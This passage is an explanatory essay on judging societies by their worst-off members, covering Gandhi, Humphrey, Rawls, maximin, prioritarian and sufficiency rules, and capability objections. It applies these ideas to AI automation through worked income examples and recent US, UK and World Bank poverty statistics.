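# Judging a Society by Its Least Fortunate Members, and What That Implies for AI

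## What it means to judge a society by its least fortunate members

Many moral and political traditions share the idea that a society should be judged by how its least fortunate members live, not by how its members live on average. These two standards can disagree. Imagine two societies of ten households each. In society A, nine households have an income of $100,000 a year and the tenth has $10,000. In society B, nine households have $70,000 and the tenth has $40,000. Society A is better by mean income, which is $91,000 compared with $67,000 in B, but society B is better by the income of its poorest household.

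Two people can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose differently. One who goes by the average picks A by a wide margin, while one who goes by the least fortunate picks B, because the tenth household there has four times as much to live on.

Income stands in here for *welfare*, which is how well a person's life goes, whether measured by income, resources, what the person is able to do, or satisfaction. The *least fortunate*, or *worst off*, are the people with the lowest welfare in a society. The *average standard* is the view that the better society is the one with the higher mean welfare (total welfare divided by the number of people). This view counts the poor, but its critics dislike that it gives a thousand dollars the same weight no matter who receives it. If each of the nine richer households in A gained $1,000 and the tenth lost $8,000, the mean would rise by $100, and the tenth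 household would be left with $2,000.

### The claim, stated exactly

The rival claim is that the better of two societies is the one whose least fortunate members have higher welfare. The best-known exact version is the difference principle of the American philosopher John Rawls, but the plain statement is enough to start with, once a few misreadings are corrected.

The standard of judging a society by its least fortunate members applies to the society's laws, markets, taxes, public services and customs taken together, not to individual acts. A surgeon who operates on a rich patient, or a cook who opens a restaurant where no poor person will ever eat, has done nothing wrong by this standard. The society is judged by how people fare under the whole arrangement, which includes whatever the surgeon and the cook pay in tax.

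The standard also concerns how much the poorest have, not how far they are below the richest. Suppose that in society C all ten households live on $9,000. C has no income inequality, but it ranks below both A and B because its households have less than the poorest household in either. Now suppose that society D has nine households on $200,000 and one on $45,000. The gap between top and bottom is $155,000, compared with $30,000 in B, but D still ranks above B because its poorest household has $5,000 more. People who dislike D are usually concerned about something else, such as the political influence that large fortunes can buy. That may well be a good objection, but under this standard it counts only to the extent that the influence makes life worse for those at the bottom.

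"The least fortunate" means whoever is worst off at a given time, so the people it refers to can change. If a household in B loses its livelihood and drops from $70,000 to $30,000, it becomes the worst off, and the society has got worse by this standard even though the household that used to be poorest has lost nothing. This matters a good deal for automation, which can put people at the bottom who were not there before.

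### Johnson, Gandhi and Humphrey

Speeches and essays often quote three earlier statements of the idea. Their meanings differ somewhat, and each has a slightly messy history.

The oldest belongs to Samuel Johnson, the English writer and lexicographer. According to the quotation collection WIST, he said "A decent provision for the poor is the true test of civilization" in 1770. A Rev. Dr. Maxwell reported the remark, and James Boswell printed it in his *Life of Samuel Johnson* in 1791. Johnson also called the condition of the poor "the true mark of national discrimination", meaning what distinguishes one nation from another. Presumably he thought that comfortable people live in much the same way everywhere, so a visitor learns little about a country from them. By poverty he meant real want. Neale, in *Samuel Johnson’s Observations on Poverty*, points to a 1750 essay in which Johnson described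 it as a "species of misery", and to his irritation with authors who used the word without understanding the condition.

In 1776, the economist Adam Smith made a similar claim, but about the majority. He wrote that no society can flourish when "the far greater part of the members are poor and miserable". A country where nine-tenths of the people are comfortable and one-tenth are wretched would satisfy Smith's condition but still fail Johnson's test.

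Mohandas Gandhi, who led the movement for India's independence from Britain, left a piece of advice now known as his talisman. Anyone in doubt about what to do should recall "the face of the poorest and the weakest man" they have seen, and ask whether the step they are considering will be of any use to him and give him back "control over his own life and destiny." Sources disagree about when Gandhi wrote this. *Gandhi's Talisman*, a page on a website about his life and works, calls it one of his last notes, from 1948, and cites the second volume of *The Last Phase* (1958). ServiceSpace's *My Life is My Message* dates it to 8 August 1947 and cites a volume of the collected works. According to *The Gandhi Talisman*, Gandhi put the advice in a letter to a friend tormented by doubts, the letter went astray, and someone later wrote out the words from memory, which may explain some of the confusion.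 The substance is the same in every version, but the wording varies a little ("most helpless" in one, "weakest" in another), so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single phrase.

Hubert Humphrey, a US senator and former vice president, gave the most quoted version on 1 November 1977, at the dedication of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's building in Washington. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-141* (1977) had named the building after him nine days earlier. According to WIST (2010), he said that the moral test of government is how it treats those "in the dawn of life" (children), in its twilight (the elderly), and in its shadows ("the sick, the needy and the handicapped"). Humphrey introduced the line with the words "It was once said", so he was passing on a saying, though people usually credit him with it.

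Humphrey gave his own reasoning in a speech the year before. In *Remarks of Senator Hubert H. Humphrey* (1976), he told a conference on community services that he believed in market forces "up to a point", and that government exists to establish justice before those forces have "allowed the strong to devour the weak". He compared the market to a disease, which will also work itself out if left alone, by killing the people with the least immunity. He cited the national product to work out what the country could afford, not to measure how well it was doing. Spending $500 billion on rebuilding cities over ten years, he said, would come to about a third of a single year's national product, which was then $1.4 trillion.

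Johnson was talking about what a society provides, and Humphrey about how a government treats certain groups, not all of whom are badly off (many children and old people live very well). Gandhi's advice, taken literally, is for a person considering a single step. It is also stricter than the claim about societies, because a step that does not affect the poorest fails Gandhi's test but makes the society that takes it neither better nor worse. To use the talisman as a test of societies, one has to apply it to everything a society does, taken together.

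### Gandhi's objection to labour-saving machines

Gandhi applied this idea to automation, which in his day mainly meant textile mills. In *Machinery*, a chapter of his 1909 book *Hind Swaraj*, he called machinery the chief symbol of modern civilization and "a great sin". He wrote that the mill workers of Bombay had become slaves, and that the women among them had not been starving before there were mills. He even thought Indians would do better to keep buying flimsy cloth from Manchester than to build more mills in India.

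On its own, the chapter reads as an attack on all machines, but Gandhi's later statements are more careful. *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, a selection in the Cambridge edition of the book, includes his 1924 statement that he objected to "the craze for machinery, not machinery as such". Men went on saving labour, he said, until thousands were out of work and starving on the streets. He wanted to save labour too, but "not for a fraction of mankind, but for all". He made an exception for the Singer sewing machine, which he said Singer had devised out of love for his wife, to spare her the tedium of stitching by hand. When a questioner pointed out that sewing machines come from factories full of power-driven machinery, Gandhi answered that the state should own such factories.

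Gandhi's objection to machinery depended heavily on how he saw India's circumstances. In 1922 he described 750,000 villages in which millions of people had no work for at least four months of the year. He thought the peasants needed a second occupation, which hand-spinning could supply in every home, and that gigantic mills would take this work away, however cheap their cloth. In 1931 he said explicitly that machinery does harm when "millions of hands not otherwise occupied" could easily do the same thing. He added that Western observers were too quick to assume that what held for their countries held for India.

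The argument is that a machine takes over work people had been doing, those people have nothing else to turn to because the country already has more workers than jobs, and the saving goes to the machine's owner. So the owner gains while people who were already near the bottom lose, whatever happens to total output. Each step depends on circumstances and could turn out to be false. If the weavers soon find better work, or get a share of what the mill saves, this objection to the mill no longer holds. Gandhi seems to have accepted this. In 1947 he said that machine power could make a valuable contribution to economic progress, and he blamed "a few capitalists" who had used it without regard for the common man.

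He made his clearest attempt to define a machine in 1946. According to a report of his address to a conference of industries ministers, he meant an appliance that tends to displace human or animal labour rather than supplement it or make it more efficient. He added that machines, unlike human labour, have no upper limit. In the same year someone asked whether he would oppose flush toilets, which could help end untouchability, the practice of treating certain castes as polluting. He said he had no objection where water was plentiful and the change brought no hardship to the poor. He opposed machinery that "displaces labour and leaves it idle".

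His opposition to machinery did not soften steadily, however. In 1940 he was again advising people to do without it for anything they could make themselves, because, he said, it "makes you its slave". In 1945 he warned that Indians would be slaves to whoever controlled the big machinery. This complaint differs from the one about the weavers because it would still apply if the machines made every poor household richer.

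### Ends and means

The complaint about slavery belongs to a second idea, which people often confuse with the test of the least fortunate. A *means* is something a person uses to get something else, and an *end* is something that matters for its own sake. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that people are ends and that nobody may treat them merely as means. Religious writers, including Pope Leo XIV in an encyclical, have defended similar views. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting across town, which is fine because the driver has agreed to the work and is paid for it. To treat someone *merely* as a means is to use them while ignoring their standing as someone with purposes of their own.

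Gandhi held both ideas. His talisman has one question about whether the poorest person will gain and another about whether he will regain control of his life. A society can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A government could feed and house its poorest citizens well but give them no say in where they live or what they do. A poor country could consult everyone and respect their choices but have little to hand out. So a finding that AI has raised the incomes of the poorest would not settle whether the society using it treats them as ends, and treating them as ends would not show that they had enough to live on.

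### Two questions about AI

*AI automation* is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Its effects go beyond lost jobs. If a benefits office uses an AI system to assess claims, the change affects both the officer who used to assess them and the claimants, some of whom may be among the worst-off people in the country.

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems write software, work through long documents and carry out extended jobs on a computer with little supervision. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Use at work is broad but mostly occasional. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees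 used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it every day. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, rising to more than 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. These figures cover only one rich country, leave out people without jobs, and don't measure who benefits from AI.

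An invented case shows why average income can't tell us whether AI automation raises or lowers the position of the worst off. Society B has nine households on $70,000 and one on $40,000. After automation, eight of the nine richer households rise to $90,000, the ninth loses its work and falls to $30,000, and the household on $40,000 stays there. Mean income has risen from $67,000 to $79,000, but the lowest income has fallen from $40,000 to $30,000, so the society has got worse by the test of the least fortunate. With the same technology, the government could also tax the eight winners $2,000 each, then give $15,000 to the household that lost its work and $1,000 to the one on $40,000. The mean would still be $79,000, but the lowest income would be $41,000, so the society would be better off than before automation by both standards.

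Real cases are harder because the figures are uncertain and because taxes and benefits can affect how much people work and invest, which the example ignores. The judgment can also depend on whether we compare a society with AI to the same society without it, or to the same society with the same AI but different taxes. In the invented case, automation with the tax does best, no automation comes second, and automation without the tax does worst, so someone who says that AI harms the poor and someone who says it could help them may both be right.

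Testing whether societies that treat people as ends use AI differently requires evidence of how they treat people that doesn't come from their use of AI, such as the legal protections or public services they had before the systems arrived. If the evidence is instead that a country lets people appeal against a computer's decision, then countries that treat people as ends will use AI with more care by definition. Even with separate evidence, countries that protect people well may also be richer or have more capable administrations, and either could account for a difference in how they use AI.

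## How the standard ranks societies, and who counts as least fortunate

A rule for judging societies ranks them by how well each of their members lives. One such rule compares the mean, and another compares only the worst-off member of each society. There are several others, and people who agree that the poor should come first can still choose different rules.

We can compare them with one example. Suppose a country has four groups of equal size, whose members have incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 a year. Income again stands in for welfare. The country becomes able to automate much of its work with AI, and it has three options. Under A, it automates and makes no transfers. Under B, it automates and shares some of the gain through taxes and transfers. Under C, it holds automation back.

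| | Poorest group | Second group | Third group | Richest group | Mean | Sum of logarithms | Sum of −1/income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 37.5 | 13.37 | −0.188 |
| A | 8 | 22 | 60 | 150 | 60 | 14.28 | −0.194 |
| B | 14 | 24 | 50 | 100 | 47 | 14.33 | −0.143 |
| C | 11 | 21 | 41 | 81 | 38.5 | 13.55 | −0.175 |

The two richer groups have 60 less in B than in A, while the two poorer groups have only 8 more. Most of that 60 is income that nobody in B earns, perhaps because the taxes discourage investment. So the example makes transfers look rather bad, and it would be easy to invent numbers that make them look better.

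### The mean, maximin and leximin

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the welfare of a society's n members. The average standard scores a society by

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Ranked by mean, the order is A, B, C and then the starting point. Under A, the poorest group loses 2 but the richest gains 70, and this net gain of 68 raises the mean.

*Maximin* is the rule that ranks societies by their worst-off member or group:

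score = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

The standard ranks B first with 14, then C with 11, the starting point with 10, and A last with 8. Only the least fortunate group affects the score, so B would still score 14 if its richest group had 1,000 or only 25.

Maximin ranks two societies as equal whenever their lowest incomes are equal, even if everyone else is richer in one of them. Suppose the government under A took 2 from the richest group and gave it to the poorest, making the incomes 10, 22, 60 and 148. Three groups would be richer than at the start and none would be poorer, but maximin ranks the two as equal because the lowest income is 10 in both. *Leximin*, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third if those tie too, and so on. It ranks the new arrangement above the start because the second-lowest income is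 22 rather than 20. The original four options have no ties at the bottom, so leximin puts them in the same order as maximin.

Both rules require less information than the mean, because they depend only on who is worse off than whom, within and between the societies. If we replace incomes with their logarithms, or use any other scale that keeps people in the same order, the rules still rank the societies the same way. The ranking by the mean can change, and on a logarithmic scale B overtakes A. This makes the rules attractive to anyone who can tell a hard life from a comfortable one but doubts that welfare can be measured in units.

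### The difference principle

Rawls's difference principle resembles maximin but has more parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* quotes his requirement that inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". He meant inequalities in income, wealth, powers and positions of responsibility. Under the principle, a society should adopt the feasible economic system in which its least advantaged class does best.

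Rawls sets two conditions that a society may not trade for higher income. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, such as free speech, the vote and a free choice of occupation. There must also be fair equality of opportunity, which means roughly that people with the same talent and motivation have the same prospects whatever family they come from. Suppose B works only because the government assigns people to jobs and forbids them to leave. Maximin applied to income would still rank B first, but Rawls would rule B out before comparing incomes, leaving C as the best.

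The word "greatest" also makes the principle demanding. B leaves the poorest group better off than at the start, but if a fourth arrangement could give that group 16, B would not satisfy the principle. Rawls pictured a curve showing how the position of the poor changes as the rich get richer. At first both gain, because higher rewards encourage more work and investment. After the curve peaks, the rich can gain more only while the poor lose, so the best arrangement under the principle is the one at the peak. If B is the peak in the example, moving from B to A adds 50 to the richest group and takes 6 from the poorest.

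For Rawls, which system reaches the peak was an empirical question. Under ideal conditions, he expected it to be either a market form of socialism or what he called a property-owning democracy, in which most people own some productive wealth. He ruled out both laissez-faire and the capitalist welfare state. So if B is a country where a few people own the machines and everyone else receives transfers, he would probably have looked for a better system.

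### Prioritarian sums

Under maximin, no gain to the other groups can make up for even a tiny loss at the bottom. *Prioritarianism* is less strict. A gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, but gains to others still count. To put this into a formula, we add up a score for each person, where the score rises with welfare but rises ever more slowly:

W = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

One choice for f is the natural logarithm, which makes equal percentage changes count equally, so going from 10 to 20 adds as much as going from 40 to 80. Under A, the poorest group's income falls by 20 per cent, which lowers the total by 0.22. The other groups' incomes rise by 10, 50 and 87.5 per cent, which adds 0.10, 0.41 and 0.63. The total rises by about 0.91, so A ranks above the starting point even though the poorest group loses. The full order is B, A, C and then the starting point, with B only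 slightly ahead of A.

Another choice is f(x) = −1/x. The score is negative, but it still rises with income, from −0.1 at an income of 10 to −0.0125 at 80. The poorest group's fall from 10 to 8 lowers its score by 0.025, while the gains of the other three groups add up to only 0.019. A therefore drops below the start, and the order becomes B, C, start, A, the same as under maximin.

Both formulas belong to a family named after the British economist Anthony Atkinson:

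W = the sum of xᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or the sum of ln xᵢ when ε = 1

The inequality aversion parameter, ε (epsilon), sets how fast the weight on a gain falls as the recipient gets richer. A small gain at income x has a weight of 1/x^ε. With ε = 1, an extra dollar for the group on 10 counts 8 times as much as an extra dollar for the group on 80. With ε = 2, which scores each income x as −1/x, it counts 64 times as much. With ε = 0, it counts the same, so societies are again ranked by their mean income. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

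The order of the four options depends on ε. A ranks first until ε reaches about 0.95, and B ranks first from there on. A falls behind C at about 1.6 and behind the starting point a little above 1.8. No measurement would settle the right value of ε, which makes some people suspicious of the whole approach, but using the mean also involves choosing a value, because it sets ε to zero.

At ε = 2, the formula agrees with maximin only because of the particular numbers in the example. If the poorest group's income fell by one per cent, from 10 to 9.9, while the other three groups' incomes doubled to 40, 80 and 160, maximin would rank the new society below the original. The sum of −1/x would rank it well above the original (−0.145 against −0.188).

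The World Bank publishes a figure of this kind, the Prosperity Gap, which its *Poverty* describes as the average shortfall from a standard of $28 a day. Each person's shortfall is the factor by which their income would have to grow to reach $28, so someone on $14 counts as 2 and someone on $2.80 counts as 10. Apart from its sign and scale, the gap is the average of −1/x, where x is income, so it falls fastest when the very poorest gain. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the gap halved between 1990 and 2013 and has narrowed by barely 1 per cent a year since.

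People with quite different views can rank incomes the same way by adding up their logarithms. Someone who cares only about average welfare might do this because she thinks an extra thousand dollars improves a rich person's life less than a poor person's. She uses the logarithm only to estimate how money affects welfare, and gives nobody priority. A prioritarian first converts income to welfare, then gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off.

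### A floor

On the *sufficiency view*, what matters most is that everyone reaches an adequate floor. With a floor of 12, B is the only one of the four options that leaves nobody below it. The view needs some further rule to rank the other three. Counting the people below the floor doesn't separate them, since the poorest group is below 12 in each. Adding up how far people fall short does:

shortfall = the sum of (floor − xᵢ) over everyone below the floor

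The poorest group is short by 1 under C, by 2 at the start and by 4 under A. In practice, the choice between counting people and adding up shortfalls matters a lot, because a government that wants to reduce the count will do best by helping people just under the line. Raising a household from 11.9 to 12.1 reduces the count, but raising one from 8 to 11 does not.

The choice also depends heavily on where the floor is. If it is 7, all four options clear it, and someone who then goes by the average will choose A. Rawls called combinations like this "mixed conceptions". Under them, a society protects the basic liberties and some form of equal opportunity, guarantees a minimum income, and above that minimum aims for the highest average. He admitted they are much harder to argue against than the average standard alone.

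One proposal he considered sets the minimum at a third of the median income, the income of the person in the middle. For the incomes in the table, that minimum is 10 at the start, 13.7 under A, 12.3 under B and 10.3 under C. Only A fails to meet it, because gains by its middle groups make its minimum the highest of the four, while its poorest group has the lowest income.

Rawls also included a floor in his own theory. He thought a just constitution should guarantee the minimum people need to use their liberties, but that legislators rather than courts should apply the difference principle.

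### Why the rules disagree

Every group has more under B than under C or at the start. Any rule that ranks an outcome higher when every group has more therefore puts B ahead of both, and none of the rules gives a reason to hold automation back if B is available. The disagreement is about A, the only option that makes some people richer and others poorer than they were at the start.

The measures differ in how much the richest group would have to gain to make up for the poorest group's fall from 10 to 8, if nothing else changed. By the mean, a gain of 2 is enough. By the sum of logarithms, it takes a gain of 20, because the richest group's 80 has to rise by the same factor, 1.25, that would restore the poorest group. With −1/x, no gain to the richest group is large enough, because the poorest group's loss lowers the total by 0.025 and even an infinite income for the richest group would add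 only 0.0125. Under maximin, no gain to the second, third or richest group can make up for the loss.

The choice gets harder if B is not available, for instance because the government can't collect the taxes or the richest group can block them. Then the country has to choose between A and C. The mean and the sum of logarithms favour A, while maximin and the sum of −1/x favour C. Gandhi's objection to the textile mills comes close to choosing C because he saw no prospect of B. (Whether anyone should accept a rule as strict as maximin is a separate matter, on which philosophers have argued at length.)

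### Rawls's least advantaged class

These formulas can rank societies only after someone decides whose welfare to count and how to measure it. Rawls measured people's positions by *primary goods*, the things people have reason to want whatever their plans in life. They include rights and liberties, income and wealth, and powers and positions of responsibility. For the difference principle, he identified the least advantaged as the lowest income class, the one with "the least expectations".

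In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested two ways to define this class: people with less than half the median income, or people with the income and wealth of unskilled workers. These can be quite different groups. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) gives a median household income of $87,460 for 2025, half of which is $43,730. A household at the 10th percentile had less than half that amount, about $20,010, according to *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026). If the class includes every household below half the median, a policy could raise its average income by helping households on $40,000 while doing nothing for those on $15,000.

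Rawls later limited the least advantaged to "fully cooperating" members of society, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These are people whose physical and mental capacities are in the normal range and who do their share of the work. People who can work but are unwilling to, where plenty of work is available, "must somehow support themselves".

The condition about available work matters for automation. If machines take over a person's job and no other work is available, that person isn't refusing to do their share, so it would be odd to exclude them from the least fortunate on that ground. But Rawls thought of the shares under his principle as what people receive for taking part in production, and it isn't obvious how the idea extends to a society where many people can't take part.

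### The capability objection

Critics object that Rawls's definition leaves out people with severe disabilities. The encyclopedia cites the philosophers Eva Kittay (1999) and Martha Nussbaum (2006) and the economist Amartya Sen (2009). Someone who needs a wheelchair, a carer and an adapted home is less able to travel, work or see friends than someone with the same income who doesn't need them. Sen and Nussbaum argue that we should look at *capabilities*, what a person is able to do and be.

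This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a few members of the second group each need 14 a year for care and equipment before they can do what others do without help. Their incomes are 20 at the start, 22 under A, 24 under B and 21 under C, so they have 6, 8, 10 and 7 left. They are the worst off, or level with the worst off, in every case, so maximin ranks B first, then A, then C, then the start. A was the worst option for the least fortunate when we measured income alone, but it is second best when we count the cost of disability.

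Subtracting a sum of money is a crude way to represent the objection, because some of what a disabled person lacks may not be for sale. A wheelchair user can't get up the stairs of a public building with no lift, whatever their income. On a capability measure, a new machine that lets someone communicate or move around could do more for the least fortunate than a cash transfer. Moving a service online in a form blind people can't use could also do harm that wouldn't show up in income surveys.

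Rawls accepted part of the criticism. He agreed with Sen that basic capabilities are "of first importance", and that whether primary goods are a fair measure depends on assumptions about people's capabilities. He also agreed that it would be unfair to use the same index of goods for people with serious disabilities as for everyone else. But he thought other principles, not the difference principle, should determine what society owes to people with severe disabilities. These include principles of health care, which he saw as following from fair equality of opportunity, and principles of special assistance that he did not spell out.

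Rawls therefore held that society owes these people something. He based their claim on fair equality of opportunity, which comes before the difference principle, so the claim is fairly strong. But he never said how large it is. A society could raise the wages of its unskilled workers as far as possible, satisfy the difference principle, and still have its worst-off members in badly run institutions. This is a serious gap for the ordinary idea that we should judge a society by its least fortunate, which Humphrey meant to cover disabled people too.

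### Countries, lifetimes and individuals

Rawls's principle compares economic systems for one society, so it leaves out everyone abroad. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The American household on $20,010 a year has about $55 a day. Even if four people share it, each has roughly four times the World Bank's line after inflation. If we rank the whole world by maximin, almost nothing that happens to poor Americans will affect the result. A country could also choose B and lift its own poorest group from 10 to 14, while its automated factories take over sewing work that people in a much poorer country used to do. B would then be an improvement within the country but possibly not for the world.

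The period of time matters as well. Suppose that two people alternate, one on 10 and the other on 80, and change places every year. Another pair have steady incomes of 30 and 40. In any single year the lowest income is 10 for the first pair and 30 for the second, so the second pair does better by maximin. Over a lifetime, each of the first pair averages 45, while the poorer of the second pair averages 30, and the order reverses. (This assumes that people can save and borrow. Someone who can't may go hungry in the bad years.)

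Official statistics nearly always cover a single year, so they group a medical student with little income with a cleaner who has been poor for forty years. A well-paid translator who loses her work to AI at 58 may appear near the bottom of the income distribution, although she has been far from the worst off over her whole life. It is still reasonable to worry about her, but someone who compares whole lives would probably put the cleaner first.

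The last choice is whether to compare groups or individuals. The example assumes that everyone in a group has the same income, which no real group has. Suppose that the average in B's poorest group is still 14, but one person in ten has only 5 because a benefit payment went wrong, while the others have 15. B scores 14 and comes first if we compare groups, but it scores 5, below even A, if we compare individuals. A class average can therefore hide the people the standard is supposed to be about. But judging a society by its single worst-off individual is hardly usable, because in a country of millions somebody is always in terrible circumstances that no economic policy would change. Rawls avoids this problem by choosing a class, though his approach misses some people.

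### What current figures show about the bottom

Median household income in the United States rose by 2.6 per cent after inflation in 2025, to the highest level since records began in 1967, as Contreras reported from Census data. Income at the 90th percentile (higher than that of nine households in ten) rose by 1.7 per cent to about $261,300. Income at the 10th percentile showed no statistically significant change, meaning that any measured difference could easily be due to chance in the sample.

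The year before looked similar at the bottom. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* found that income rose 4.2 per cent at the 90th percentile in 2024, with no significant change at the 10th percentile or the median. Incomes there may still have risen. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI economists react to 2024 Census data on income and poverty* (2025) pointed out that the best estimate for the 10th percentile was a rise of 2.2 per cent, more than the 1.3 per cent at the median. The sample was too small to distinguish the 2.2 per cent rise from zero.

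Over a longer period, incomes at the bottom did rise, but more slowly than those higher up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared Census figures for 2009 and 2024 and found that income after inflation rose nearly 17 per cent at the low end, from $17,060 to $19,900. The median rose by 20 per cent and the top-tenth figure by nearly 30 per cent. By maximin, the United States of 2024 was better than that of 2009, even though the gap between top and bottom had widened.

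Other measures of the same country give different results. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation in Washington, cited an early estimate from the national accounts in which the poorest fifth of households gained 1.5 per cent in 2025, against 2.1 per cent overall. The official poverty rate fell slightly to 10.2 per cent, about 34.5 million people. The Supplemental Poverty Measure, which takes account of taxes, benefits, housing costs and medical bills, held steady at 13.1 per cent. Medical expenses put an estimated 7.7 million more people below its poverty line. Child poverty was at a record low in 2025 by the official measure, but the record low by the supplemental measure was in 2021, when the government had temporarily expanded the child tax credit, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021* noted.

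The Department for Work and Pensions' *Households Below Average Income* (2026) found that median income in Britain rose by 5 per cent after inflation in the year to March 2025. It also found that incomes after housing costs fell slightly at the very bottom, although its estimates there are uncertain. A single year is weak evidence, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies found that incomes grew at a similarly slow pace for rich and poor over the three years from 2021–22. It also suspected that part of the 5 per cent rise was a correction, because the previous year's sample had shown a fall in earnings that tax records did not confirm.

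The contrast is much starker worldwide. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* put average consumption at $13 per person a day in 1990 and $22 in 2026, a rise of about 70 per cent. Among people in extreme poverty, the average rose from $1.80 to $1.95, or about 10 per cent by the bank's calculation, and that average has fallen over the past decade.

That comparison makes the record look worse than it was, because people who escape extreme poverty drop out of the second average. If three people live on $1.00, $2.00 and $2.90 a day, their average is $1.97. If each gains 20 per cent, the third has $3.48 and no longer counts as extremely poor. The average for the other two is $1.80, which is lower than before even though everyone is better off. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, an improvement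 that the average for those who remain doesn't reflect.

It is better to follow a fixed position in the distribution, such as the poorest tenth of a region, and the World Bank did this too. Between 2000 and 2019, consumption grew at almost every level in all six regions it studied. In Sub-Saharan Africa it grew faster in percentage terms for poorer households than for richer ones, though not fast for anyone. Between 2019 and 2025, growth among the poorest there was close to zero. Consumption at the bottom fell in the region made up of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, while poorer households in South Asia kept gaining. So for recent years, and in the regions where most of the very poorest live, this fairer comparison still supports the World Bank's claim that they are being left behind.

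About one person in ten worldwide lives in extreme poverty, the same rate as in 2019, according to the World Bank's 2026 report. About 2.9 billion more people live on between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, and a single bad shock could push most of them back into extreme poverty. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

### What household surveys miss

Nearly all of this evidence comes from household surveys, which are least reliable for the people at the bottom. Some errors make the poor look poorer than they are. In 2022–23, 12 per cent of British families received universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age, but only 9 per cent of families in the official survey reported it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated that when the government replaced people's answers with its own payment records, measured income rose by 9.8 per cent at the 10th percentile and 2.9 per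 cent at the median. The correction at the 10th percentile was about twice as large as the year's much-noticed rise in median income.

The new figures may still be wrong, because benefit recipients are also less likely to be in the sample and the payment records don't fix that. The department plans to give more weight to the recipients it does reach, which could push measured poverty up again.

American statisticians have found similar errors, which vary from year to year. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) combined survey answers with government records and estimated supplemental poverty at 5.6 per cent in 2020, 3.5 percentage points below the survey figure. The Bureau's *National Experimental Well-Being Statistics (NEWS)* reports a gap for children of 1.5 points in 2018 and 3.8 points in 2020, but no significant difference in 2019 or 2021. Because these errors vary, they can distort the trend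 and make it look as though the poor gained or lost in a year when they did neither.

Other errors make the least fortunate look better off than they are. In *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (2013), Carr-Hill pointed out that household surveys exclude by design the homeless, people in institutions, and nomadic or pastoralist populations. He added that surveys often miss people they are supposed to cover, including those in fragile or broken-up households, slums, and dangerous areas. He estimated that surveys missed 250 million people worldwide, many of them among the poorest. In *Non-Household Populations* (2015), he applied the same criticism to the United Kingdom.

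The estimate is old and necessarily rough, but it is large next to the official count of the extremely poor. The World Bank applies the poverty rate it finds in surveys to each country's whole population, which in effect assumes that the people the surveys miss are extremely poor at the same rate as everyone else. If half of Carr-Hill's 250 million were in extreme poverty, instead of one in ten, the true total would be about 100 million higher than the official count.

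Many countries also go years without a new survey, and a new one can change poverty estimates substantially. In March 2026, the World Bank (2026) added new data from Pakistan and raised its estimate of extreme poverty in that region by 21 million people. Six months later, it lowered the world total by 22.5 million, mostly because of new survey data for South Asia. In that September update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024, and projected 9.8 per cent for 2026. The revision to the 2024 figure was 0.3 percentage points, as large as the decline projected from 2024 to 2026.

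## Arguments for putting the worst off first, and the objections

Hardly anyone objects to helping the worst off when nobody else loses anything. People disagree about how much others should give up to help them, and the most extreme answer is maximin, which requires others to give up any amount. Rawls's best-known argument for something close to maximin is a thought experiment in which he asked what rules people would choose for their society if none of them knew who they would be in it. He called this situation the *original position*, and the missing knowledge the *veil of ignorance*.

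### Choosing without knowing who you are

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Principles of justice are fair if people would agree to them in a fair situation.
2. A situation is fair only if nobody in it can tailor the principles to their own advantage. So the choosers know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life.
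3. Each chooser wants the best prospects they can get for themselves, measured in primary goods such as liberties and income.
4. The choice is for life, and the choosers can't work out how likely they are to end up in any particular position. In such a case it is rational to look at the worst outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is best.
5. The worst position under Rawls's own principles (equal liberties, fair opportunity, then the difference principle) is better than the worst position under the average standard.

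People behind the veil of ignorance would therefore choose Rawls's principles, even if they were selfish. A selfish person who may turn out to be a cleaner has to look at the rules from a cleaner's point of view, just as someone who cared about cleaners would.

The fourth step uses maximin as a rule for one person facing a risky choice, and the argument is meant to lead from there to a rule for societies. Rawls knew that maximin is a poor rule for most everyday decisions. In *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that it makes sense only when the chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about anything above the minimum that maximin secures, and has other options whose possible outcomes a person could hardly accept. He thought the original position met all three conditions. The average standard could in principle permit slavery if the masters gained enough, and someone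 who might be one of the slaves has good reason to avoid that gamble.

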